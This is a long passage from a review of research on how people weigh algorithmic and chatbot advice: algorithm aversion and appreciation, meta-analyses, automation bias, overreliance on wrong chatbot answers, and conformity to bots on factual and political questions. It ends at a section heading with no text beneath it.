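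Across the studies, most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose the model, while most of those who had seen its predictions chose the human. In the first study, people who had seen both the model's predictions and their own chose the model about 40 percentage points less often than people who had not seen the model's. (This gap, like those for the other studies, follows from the paper's test statistics.)

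This choice cost them money. The model's predictions were off by an average of 22 percentiles and the participants' by 27. As a result, the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people chose the model significantly less often than people who had not seen it perform.

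Still, the model they saw was not impressive. If the students' percentiles were evenly spread, answering 50 every time would be off by 25 points on average, only slightly worse than the model.

Two online studies gave 410 and 1,036 people an easier task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. The model's error was about half the participants', and the gap shrank to about 13 and 15 points. It may have shrunk because the model had a larger advantage, but these studies also had different participants from the first and paid for only one forecast. In another study, 354 people chose between the model and a previous participant, and the gap was about 24 points, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

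Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's. Seeing the model's predictions lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's predictions lowered confidence in that person in only one.

Another measure in the larger airline study doesn't show this asymmetry. People who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. People who had watched the model expected it to get 15 right, and people who had tried the task expected to get 8 right themselves. Both expectations roughly halved, so people seem to have lost about as much confidence in themselves as in the model.

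Lower expectations don't fully explain the choices, though. Among participants in this study who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. Across all five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially after seeing the model perform.

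Later experiments have not consistently found that people penalize machines more than humans for their mistakes. Bogert and colleagues found a slightly larger penalty for the algorithm than for the crowd. But the adults in Flanagan and colleagues' word game treated an erring robot and an erring woman alike, and Darrah and colleagues' participants did not turn against an imperfect algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline study partly because some similar studies had produced weaker results.

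### Having no control over the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could alter its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. Everyone learned beforehand that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, 32 per cent chose the model's. The share rose to 76 per cent when they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 per cent when they could overrule it for 10 of the 20 students.

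In a second experiment, with 816 people, more chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. The model was chosen by 47 per cent of people who couldn't change its forecasts, 71 per cent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent with a limit of 5 and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little about an average error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted a say in the forecast for its own sake. Those who chose the model changed its forecasts by less than they were allowed to, on average by 5 percentiles with a limit of 10 and by 1.3 with a limit of 2.

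People who could adjust the forecasts also earned more, because more of them relied on the model. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how accurate these had been, and then chose a method for the next ten. Those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts in the first round were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model was better than they were. They were also more likely to choose it again, although by then they knew it made errors.

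In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. People who refuse to commit to an algorithm's forecasts may dislike committing to anyone's, so their refusal may have little to do with machines.

### Tasks that seem to need a human

Both sets of experiments asked for predictions with a correct answer. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, compared a wide range of tasks and found that people trusted and relied on algorithms less when a task seemed subjective. They ran four online experiments with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the same researchers explain that consumers often assume algorithms will be less effective at tasks that people approach with intuition or emotion. This assumption would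 explain why people avoid using algorithms for those tasks.

If so, describing the same task differently should change how much people rely on the algorithm. Castelo and colleagues tested this with advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the research, reports that people clicked more often on an advertisement that presented choosing a date as a matter for quantifiable data. A click shows interest in the advice but doesn't show that the person would follow it. But the abstract reports more generally that people trusted and used algorithms more when a task seemed more objective. People also used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed more human-like in understanding emotion.

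Logg and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their participants gave more weight to advice labelled "algorithm" even when predicting how someone would rate a possible date. But that task had a correct answer, and the only other advice came from strangers with no special knowledge of the person. Someone choosing a date for herself may think that an algorithm doesn't know her well enough.

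*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the findings of Castelo and colleagues. In a preregistered online experiment, people evaluated answers to objective and subjective economics questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

### How appreciation and aversion can both be true

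Some of the disagreement is over what "algorithm aversion" means. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* collects several definitions, some of which describe a person who relies on a human even when this leads to a worse outcome, as Dietvorst's participants did. Another describes a person who discounts a computer's advice more than identical advice from a human. Logg and colleagues tested for this and found that people discounted the human's advice more.

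A choice between two judges is also much more sensitive to small changes in confidence than a weight is. Suppose a woman thinks that the error variance of a model's forecasts is 0.8 times that of her own, and that their errors are independent. If she has to choose, she should choose the model. If she can combine the forecasts, the best weight on the model's is 1/(1 + 0.8), or 0.56. Suppose she then sees the model make some mistakes and raises her estimate of its error variance to 1.2 times her own. She should now choose her own forecasts, but the best weight on the model's falls only to 0.45. If many people revised their estimates in this way, an experiment that offered a choice would find a collapse in the model's popularity, while one that measured the weight of advice would find a modest decline.

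The confidence ratings in Dietvorst and colleagues' first study fit this account. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 and in themselves at 2.7. Among people who had seen both sets of predictions, confidence in the model was lower, at 2.63, and almost identical to their confidence in themselves, at 2.66.

The first experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* gives more direct evidence. Only 32 per cent of people chose the model when they had to use it exclusively or not at all. A separate group, told of the same model and the same average error, saw each of its forecasts and could use them however they liked. Their final forecasts were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing the model's. Seeing the forecasts therefore closed more than half the gap, even though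 most people given the all-or-nothing choice rejected the model. This is a larger effect than in any of Logg and colleagues' labelling experiments, though the order may have helped, since this group saw the model's forecast before making their own.

Results also depend on whose judgment the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues' experiments compared it with strangers' guesses, while most of Dietvorst's compared it with the participant's own judgment. In the first of Logg's experiments, participants gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.45 and other people's advice 0.30. Someone with those weights trusts the algorithm more than other people but slightly less than herself. With the same level of trust, she would show algorithm appreciation in Logg's experiment and algorithm aversion in Dietvorst's.

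Logg's participants had also never seen the algorithm make a mistake. The two teams got similar results when they ran nearly the same test. In the airline task, two thirds of Logg's participants chose the algorithm's judgment over their own, as did most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform.

### What the meta-analyses show

Comparing these few experiments involves a lot of guesswork because they differ in several ways at once. Meta-analyses pool many studies and can check whether the same explanations hold more widely. They usually express a preference for AI or humans as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Here, a positive d means people favour the AI.

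Studies also differ in whether the task seems to need knowledge of the individual. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin* by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, tests whether this matters, using 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and also think the task doesn't require personalisation, meaning attention to someone's individual circumstances. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives sales forecasts as an example of a task that meets both conditions. It also describes patients who prefer a doctor to a more accurate AI for identifying skin cancer, because they feel that a medical decision requires an understanding of their own situation.

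When both conditions held, people preferred AI, with an average d of 0.27. Otherwise they preferred humans, with an average d of −0.50. These effects are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person's rating of the AI would be higher than another random person's rating of the human about 58 per cent of the time in the first case, and lower about 64 per cent of the time in the second.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* divides the studies further, by kind of task. The table gives the average d for each kind, with eight outliers removed.

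| | Personalisation seen as unnecessary | Personalisation seen as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The need for personalisation made a large difference only when AI seemed more capable, perhaps because people already have enough reason to reject an AI they consider incompetent. A rough average of the four figures, weighted by the number of effects behind each, is about −0.23, so the studies overall lean towards aversion.

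The pattern also held when the researchers excluded lower-quality studies. But coders, rather than the original participants, judged how capable AI seemed at each task. A coder who thinks AI is better than people at a task probably also prefers it for that task, so the ratings may partly measure the same preference they are meant to explain. The claim about personalisation depends heavily on the figure of −0.43, which comes from only 27 effects in 14 samples. Results also varied so much that a new study of a task in the most favourable group could plausibly find a d anywhere from −0.14 to 0.67.

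A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 effects from 76,142 people and finds an average d of −0.21. Its statistical output, published as *Descriptive Statistics*, gives several tests of the explanations:

| Comparison | Average d | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human alternative: expert / non-expert | −0.27 / 0.01 | .012 |
| AI's autonomy: extensive / limited | −0.28 / −0.05 | < .001 |
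| AI's performance: inferior / superior to the human's | −0.53 / −0.11 | .011 |
| Task: subjective / objective | −0.26 / −0.19 | .37 |
| AI recognises the person's uniqueness: no / yes | −0.24 / −0.13 | .19 |

The first row supports the idea that much of the conflict comes from which humans the AI is compared with. About four fifths of the effects come from comparisons with an expert, while Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with ordinary participants. The second row fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding about control, since people showed hardly any aversion to AI with limited autonomy.

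Castelo and colleagues' explanation gets less support. The difference between subjective and objective tasks is small and could easily be due to chance, although only 69 of the effects came from subjective tasks. The *Psychological Bulletin* team also had coders rate how analytical and how emotional each task was. When the team replaced capability, personalisation or both with these ratings, it could no longer predict when people would prefer AI. People may care more about whether AI can do a task well than about whether the task is subjective.

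The two reviews have conflicting findings on robots. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, while *Not all AI is created equal* found that robots were the least popular form of AI, with a d of −0.83. That estimate comes from only 13 effects. Both reviews found that people are more favourable to AI when each participant judges either the AI or the human, rather than both. *AI aversion or appreciation?* also found more appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour, and more in countries with low unemployment.

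Neither review compared people who had seen a machine make mistakes with people who hadn't. The evidence that seeing mistakes leads people to reject a machine's advice still comes from individual experiments, whose results do not all agree.

### Whether aversion has weakened

If people reject algorithms because they think the machines are incompetent, aversion should decline as the machines improve and people get used to them. *Descriptive Statistics* shows such a decline. The average d was −0.42 for studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those published since 2020. Feelings about AI changed most, rising from −0.60 to −0.17, but stayed somewhat negative. Judgments of competence and performance rose from −0.31 to 0.02, and behaviour from −0.32 to −0.19.

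We can't tell from this trend how chatbots have affected people's attitudes, because the latest studies in the analysis date from 2023 and most of the research must have preceded ChatGPT. The trend may also partly reflect researchers choosing different tasks in later years. The latest studies in the *Psychological Bulletin* review date from 2022. That review found stronger aversion in countries where more people used the internet, which gives some reason to doubt that familiarity reduces aversion.

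Newer evidence is mixed. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey about how much control people want humans to keep over AI, and reports that acceptance of AI fell. This needn't conflict with the wide use of chatbots, since the results on autonomy would suggest that people may be happy to ask a chatbot for advice they can ignore and still object to an AI system that makes decisions for them.

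Peng, Sun and Feng (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, combined 46 experiments from 2019 to 2025 and found that people still preferred human agents overall. Tourists had roughly neutral opinions of the AI but were still reluctant to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues had found much the same a decade earlier, when people who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly bet on the human.

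## Following a single machine that is wrong

In several experiments, people have followed a single algorithm or chatbot to a wrong answer on questions they could have answered correctly by themselves. The line-judging experiments suggest that one plainly wrong machine would have little influence. Asch's students could see the right answer, and it took a group to mislead them; those who faced a single opponent were right on nearly every trial. Even groups of three or four robots had no detectable effect on adults judging easy lines.

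### Easy pictures and wrong labels

In *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), Yotam Liel and Lior Zalmanson took Asch's idea to crowdsourcing sites, where clients pay people small sums for short tasks. They asked workers to make simple perceptual judgments and gave them misleading advice, supposedly calculated by an AI. Their first results suggested that this advice was strongly persuasive, even compared with advice attributed to a crowd.

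*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023) reports three studies in which 1,085 workers followed clearly wrong algorithmic recommendations on 8.8 to 26.5 per cent of tasks. They were less likely to follow the same recommendations from humans. The fullest version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025), covers four studies in which 1,445 workers classified images. The workers could do this perfectly without help, so practically all of the errors must have come from the advice. Asch's students went wrong more often, but they faced a whole group in person.

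Trust in the algorithm alone does not easily explain this. If a question has two possible answers, and a person and a machine make mistakes independently, the person should switch only if the machine is more accurate than he is. Someone who never gets these pictures wrong would have to think the machine was infallible to switch. A worker who follows it must therefore doubt his own answer, or not have looked properly, or have some reason to agree that has nothing to do with accuracy.

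Liel and Zalmanson propose that the reason is normative pressure, which workers feel because workplaces and society treat algorithms as legitimate. They measured how uncomfortable workers felt about disagreeing with the AI, and this discomfort statistically accounted for part of the overreliance. But discomfort can also come from doubt. A worker who suspects he missed something will feel uneasy about overruling the AI, even if he doesn't care about anyone's approval.

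The pressure may also come from the client. Clients on these sites can refuse to pay for work they consider wrong, and a worker may suppose that a client who supplies an AI's recommendation wants him to agree with it. He may even think the client will grade his answer against the AI's. This would be the indirect kind of normative influence that Deutsch and Gerard thought an instrument might have.

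Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large impact on real life. If they had believed the AI was better at the task than they were, higher stakes should have made them follow it at least as often. The result makes more sense if some had been agreeing with the AI to save effort or avoid discomfort, and stopped when a mistake could hurt somebody.

### Automation bias

Psychologists were studying people's errors with automated equipment long before chatbots. They call the tendency to make these errors automation bias. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites work on it by Mosier and Skitka from 1996. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and errors of commission when they act on a machine's false alarm or wrong instruction. A pilot makes an error of omission if he doesn't notice an engine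 fire because the automatic warning stays silent. He makes an error of commission if the warning goes off and he shuts down a healthy engine although every gauge looks normal.

Errors of commission are closer to Asch's experiment, because the person acts against evidence in front of him. An error of omission may only mean he wasn't looking. Liel and Zalmanson's workers made errors of commission. So did the participants in *Misplaced Trust* (2020), who identified animals or compared crowds with recommendations from a machine-learning system. They rejected 9.5 per cent of the correct recommendations and only 28.7 per cent of the wrong ones. They were more likely to reject wrong recommendations that the researchers had classed as abnormal, but still accepted about 72 per cent of these for animals and 59 per cent for crowds. Some participants would have made the same mistakes unaided, so these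 figures overstate the system's influence.

### Chatbots and trick questions

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania, tested people on questions where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave gave seven questions of this type to 359 people in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. On each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

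People consulted the chatbot on slightly over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about it.

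The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one that people tend to give anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People who worked without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those who had it got 71.0 per cent right where it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent where it was set to be wrong, including questions on which they didn't consult it. If they did as well on those unconsulted questions as people who had no chatbot, their accuracy after consulting a wrong chatbot must have been about 19 per cent. The same calculation for a right chatbot gives 92 per cent, which is close to how often people followed it, so the assumption seems reasonable. A drop from 46 to 19 per cent means that wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers by about 60 per cent.

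People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 per cent on average compared with 65 per cent for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot was wrong on more of their questions. In a later experiment that measured confidence question by question, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been set to be right or wrong.

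Their trust was still reasonable. Someone who solves fewer than half of these puzzles alone should take a chatbot's answer if they think it is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and most people's experience of chatbots would support that estimate. Participants could not have known that hidden instructions had made this one wrong half the time.

### When people could say "I don't know"

Most of these experiments required participants to answer, so a person with no idea might as well have copied the machine's answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, and the language model they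 used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a replication with wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The next experiment also measured confidence and accuracy. Without money at stake, people who could consult the AI were less accurate than those who couldn't (10 per cent right, compared with 28 per cent) but more confident (an average of 76, compared with 30).

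Unlike Asch's students, who denied what they could see, most of these people probably had a vague memory of the film or none at all. They could have avoided the AI's mistakes by admitting that they didn't know, but they rarely did. The effect was just as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically, so it doesn't depend on people choosing to ask.

### Money and feedback

Shaw and Nave tried to reduce overreliance in an online experiment with 450 people. For each right answer, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery, and they learned after every question whether they had been right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people who got neither money nor feedback. They were also slightly more likely to follow its right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of it.

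However, they also did much better on the one puzzle each person answered without the chatbot. The table gives the percentage of right answers in each condition.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| No money or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Money and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points when people received neither money nor feedback, and by about 19 points when they received both. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that money and feedback reduced the harm. People may have rejected more wrong answers in the second case mainly because they had solved more of the puzzles themselves.

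Shaw and Nave always gave money and feedback together, so we can't tell from their data which one helped. Marcoccia and colleagues varied money alone, paying some people 10 cents for a right answer and taking away 10 cents for a wrong one. With those payoffs, it makes sense to answer only if you think you're more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with money at stake consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10 to 17 per cent. They still declined to answer only 2 per cent of the questions. When the researchers reminded people of the payoffs before every question, those with the AI declined 8 per cent of the questions, while those without it declined 41 per cent.

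Feedback seems to matter more than money. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. Depending on the condition, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. The questions were hard enough that students in a separate test got 47 per cent of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options.

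When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right chatbot 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the chatbot's record made no difference in that case. People tended to rely on the chatbot heavily from the start, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence of mistakes. This helps explain why Marcoccia's participants continued to accept wrong answers about films. They could lose money on an answer, but that didn't help them judge whether the AI was right.

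### Trust, effort and discomfort

Jones and colleagues' results are good evidence that trust in a machine's competence affects how often people follow it, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's record and people responded to that record when they could see it. Shaw and Nave's first experiment also supports this, since people who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But participants filled in that scale after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting the AI because they had just relied on it.

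People may also follow a machine to save themselves the work of thinking. Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were better at resisting wrong answers, as were people who scored higher on a short intelligence test. A 30-second limit per question, which should have made the shortcut more attractive, did not make people consult the chatbot or follow its wrong answers more often. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because consulting the chatbot also takes time.

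A wish to save effort can't easily explain the results on film questions, because answering "I don't know" took the least effort. People seem to have given the AI's answer because they believed it, or perhaps because they thought the researchers expected an answer. Effort and trust can also work together, since people have little reason to skip checking a machine they think is bad. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that the better an AI gets, the more its human overseers are tempted to follow it without thinking.

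The evidence for discomfort with contradicting a machine comes from Liel and Zalmanson's workers, and it doesn't apply well to the chatbot experiments. Someone who agrees with a machine only to avoid contradicting it should be privately unsure. People with chatbots were more confident, even when they were wrong, which looks like private acceptance rather than public compliance. Shaw and Nave's participants could also avoid disagreeing with the chatbot by not consulting it, and they didn't consult it on nearly half of the questions.

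### Why the robots had less influence

Four robots did not make adults at the University of Canterbury any less accurate at judging easy lines, but Liel and Zalmanson's single algorithm misled workers on at least 8.8 per cent of tasks that were also easy. If people yielded to machines mainly because of their number or physical presence, one would expect the robots to have had more influence than the algorithm.

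This is probably because participants had different beliefs about what the machines could do. Classifying images is a standard job for AI, and the workers received the algorithm's answer as a recommendation. The robots were small humanoids that appeared as fellow participants, and nothing suggested that they were good at judging length. People also quickly had reason to doubt the robots, whose answers on the easy lines were obviously wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, but people who found the puzzles hard could not tell when.

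Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the experiments also differed in other ways. Crowd-workers are paid by the task and have a reason to hurry, while people in a laboratory have an experimenter in front of them and little to do but look at the lines. Crowd-workers may also be unsure how the client wants the images classified and treat the algorithm's answer as a clue, whereas people comparing two lines already know what "the same length" means.

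## Questions of fact and questions of value compared

The questions in the last section all had right answers, even if participants couldn't always find them. Nobody can look up whether trade unions should have more power, or whether a doctor may sacrifice one patient to save five. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that groups of people can sway answers to such questions of value. Two recent experiments compare how much machines sway answers to questions of value and to questions of fact.

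### Political opinions in a group

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, tested the same people on comparing line lengths and on political questions. They recruited 210 participants on the University of Bern campus and seated each among five confederates, four of whom answered first. When the confederates gave a wrong answer about the lines, participants repeated it 33 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent if they earned a Swiss franc for each right answer.

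The participants then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. About half heard the confederates say yes to the first question and no to the other four, while the rest heard the opposite. The table gives the percentage of participants who said yes.

| Should they have more? | Group said yes | Group said no |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the federal government | 27 | 3 |
| Power for trade unions | 72 | 29 |
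| Power for the employers' association | 44 | 6 |
| Liberties for citizens | 81 | 33 |
| Freedom for companies | 46 | 8 |

The average gap is 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38 per cent. This figure can be compared with the 33 per cent for lines, even though nobody answered the political questions alone. If nobody defies the group out of contrariness, the gap equals the share of people who would say yes in one group and no in the other. These people give up their own answer, whatever it is, when the group contradicts them. The 33 per cent for lines is also roughly the share of people who gave up their own answer when contradicted, so the group seems to have influenced political answers about as much as line judgments.

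However, the participants may not have held these opinions firmly. Franzen and Mader point out that the questions were moderate and general, and that participants might rarely have thought about them. A student with no view on the employers' association gives up little by agreeing with the group. The participants had also just heard the same five people misjudge six sets of lines, which gave them a reason to distrust the group but also some practice in going along with it.

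Richard Crutchfield's 1955 study, as Franzen and Mader describe it, did include people who answered alone. Nineteen per cent of them agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58 per cent of people under group pressure. If the pressure worked in only one direction, it changed the answers of nearly half of those who would otherwise have disagreed (39 of the 81 per cent). The groups were small, with 40 people in one and 50 in the other. Their answers were anonymous, so fear of disapproval is a less likely explanation than in the Bern experiment.

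Some of these changes may last. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) reports that Levitan and Verhulst found lasting changes in people's political attitudes after they met a unanimously opposed group, even without discussion. This looks more like private acceptance than public compliance.

### Moral dilemmas in a group

Kundu and Cummins (2013) applied Asch's method to moral dilemmas, many of which ask whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several others. According to Paruzel-Czachura (2024), participants answered aloud along with a group of confederates, and their judgments shifted towards the group's. *Online Moral Conformity* reports a similar experiment that Paruzel-Czachura and two colleagues ran over Zoom.

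In the Zoom experiment, 120 adults judged eight dilemmas, either alone or after four confederates had all given the answer that most people rejected in earlier studies. In one dilemma, a surgeon could kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five patients. Nobody who answered alone found this acceptable, but 15 per cent of those who heard the confederates approve of it did.

The experiment shows that strangers on a screen can change some people's answers to dilemmas about killing. Answers shifted towards the group's on all eight dilemmas, although only four of the differences were statistically significant. The shifts were 8 to 18 percentage points, which looks small partly because some participants would have agreed with the confederates anyway. They amount to 14 to 21 per cent of those who would have given the other answer, about half the rate for questions about lines and politics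 in Bern.

Researchers disagree about why people yield on moral questions. *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment* (Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova, 2012) found that even moral norms are subject to conformity, especially when the presence of others is strong. Paruzel-Czachura notes that the effect disappeared when participants only read the confederates' answers on a computer and replied digitally. This suggests normative influence, in which people yield to avoid disapproval. But she also cites studies in which written statistics about other people's views were enough to change moral judgments, even though nobody was there to disapprove.

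In a 2020 literature review, Chituc and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that people often seem to conform on moral questions because they treat others' judgments as evidence, not purely for social reasons. They also argue that conformity makes moral judgments unreliable, so people who follow a group because they want to be right may still end up with worse judgments.

### Why machines might have less influence on values

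There is a simple argument that machines should sway people's values less than their beliefs about facts. Most of the evidence so far suggests that machines exert less social pressure than people do. If so, a machine's influence depends mainly on whether people treat its answer as evidence. They can do that only if they believe the question has a right answer and the machine is more likely to give it than a wrong one. Many people would deny that there is a right answer to how much power trade unions should have. Others may think there is one but see no reason to expect a computer program to give it.

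If machines can only guess at questions of value, their answers provide no evidence, even when many of them agree. A group of people who know no more than the machines can still make a dissenter uncomfortable. Replacing people with machines should therefore reduce influence more on questions of value than on questions of fact.

One weakness in the argument is that disputes about values usually have factual parts. Suppose a woman would support a higher minimum wage only if it didn't cost many jobs, and she isn't sure whether it would. She consults a machine that she thinks is right about such effects 80 per cent of the time, and it opposes the increase. If she knows that it judges the policy by her standard, its verdict favours, by 4 to 1, the view that many jobs would be lost. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it would oppose any increase regardless of the effect on jobs, the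 ratio falls to about 2 to 1 (0.85/0.40). She still learns something from the verdict, but less than she would from a plain answer about jobs.

Some people also treat some moral claims as objectively true or false. Someone who thinks it is a fact that torture is wrong can also think that he might be mistaken about a harder case, and that others may judge it better. Chituc and Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion suggests that this is common when the others are people. To think the same of a machine, he would need some reason to believe that it can recognise moral truths.

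A person may instead take a machine's answer as a rough summary of what other people think. This could be reasonable with a chatbot, because chatbots learn from text written by many people. This reading is most relevant to conventions, such as whether to leave a tip, where the right thing to do depends largely on what others expect. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) had 132 preschoolers make judgments alone and again after seeing two peers consistently give wrong or improper answers. The children conformed most strongly on conventions, but also on moral questions and line lengths.

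One meta-analysis of algorithm aversion found hardly more aversion on subjective tasks than on objective ones, so people don't seem to dismiss machines just because a question is subjective. Experiments that ask the same people both kinds of question can test whether machines sway them less on questions of value than on questions of fact.

### Three bots in a quiz show

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026), by two researchers at the University of Debrecen, reports an experiment that used both kinds of question. Seventy-two participants, mostly students, came to a laboratory at Heidelberg University in the summer of 2022 for what they thought was a quiz show. They answered 23 general-knowledge questions, such as which country the Cape of Good Hope is in, and rated their agreement with six statements about economic policy. Each question had five possible answers.

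The experimenters then told participants that they would play again with three bots, which had the decision-making abilities of average people and could be wrong. The bots had nicknames and AI-generated photographs of faces. Before answering, participants saw the bots' answers appear one after another, as if each bot were thinking. All three bots agreed with one another on 20 of the knowledge questions and on every policy statement. On policy, the software set the bots' position based on the participant's earlier answer. For some participants, the bots leaned toward the opposite side, and for others they took a more extreme version of the participant's own view.

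The researchers measured conformity on knowledge questions by counting switches:

knowledge index = (switches to the bots' answer / chances to switch to it) − (switches away from it / chances to switch away)

For policy, they combined each person's answers into a score and calculated how far it moved:

policy index = (second score − first score) / (bots' score − first score)

The average was 63.4 per cent for knowledge (95 per cent interval about 57 to 70) and 22.9 per cent for policy (about 16 to 30). Both were significantly above zero.

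The policy index has the same form as the weight of advice, so these students gave the bots' opinions an average weight of about 0.23. But the two indices can't be compared directly. Someone who moves halfway towards the bots on every policy statement scores 50 per cent, while someone choosing between countries either switches or doesn't. Movements in opposite directions on different policy statements can also cancel out.

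It is also unclear how much of the movement the bots caused, because no group answered the questions twice without seeing the bots' answers. Random guessing can't explain the knowledge result. A person who guessed both times would switch to the bots' answer 20 per cent of the time if he hadn't already chosen it, and leave it 80 per cent of the time if he had, giving an index of −60 per cent. But some participants may have worked out the answer between rounds, which would look like conformity whenever the bots were right.

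On policy questions, people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. This drift would look like conformity to bots that leaned the other way, but not to bots that were more extreme than the participant. The researchers found no significant difference between these two conditions, so the effect probably isn't just drift. But with about 36 people in each condition, they could have missed a sizeable difference.

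The procedure also gave people more reason to copy the bots on knowledge questions than on policy questions. The first round was an unpaid practice with 20 seconds for each question. In the second round, participants had 10 seconds for each question and earned money mainly for correct answers. The shorter time limit could have increased copying on both kinds of question, but the money gave people no reason to copy the bots' opinions on policy.

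The researchers attributed the movement on policy mainly to normative influence, since opinions have no correct answer. They also suggested that some participants might have thought the bots' agreement reflected a dataset or pooled expertise. Participants who had answered fewer knowledge questions correctly in the first round also moved more towards the bots on policy (p = .006), which supports this suggestion. Unsure people may have used the bots' opinions as information, although some participants may have been more inclined to go along with anything on the screen.

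Some participants may not have thought of the bots as machines. When the experimenters later asked participants to describe the others in their group, 90 per cent didn't call them bots. Some attributed personalities or political positions to them, and several weren't sure whether the others were bots. Participants may have forgotten the instructions, or felt that the faces and nicknames made it irrelevant that the others were bots. Part of the bots' influence on policy may have depended on their seeming like people.

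### Three chatbots that argue

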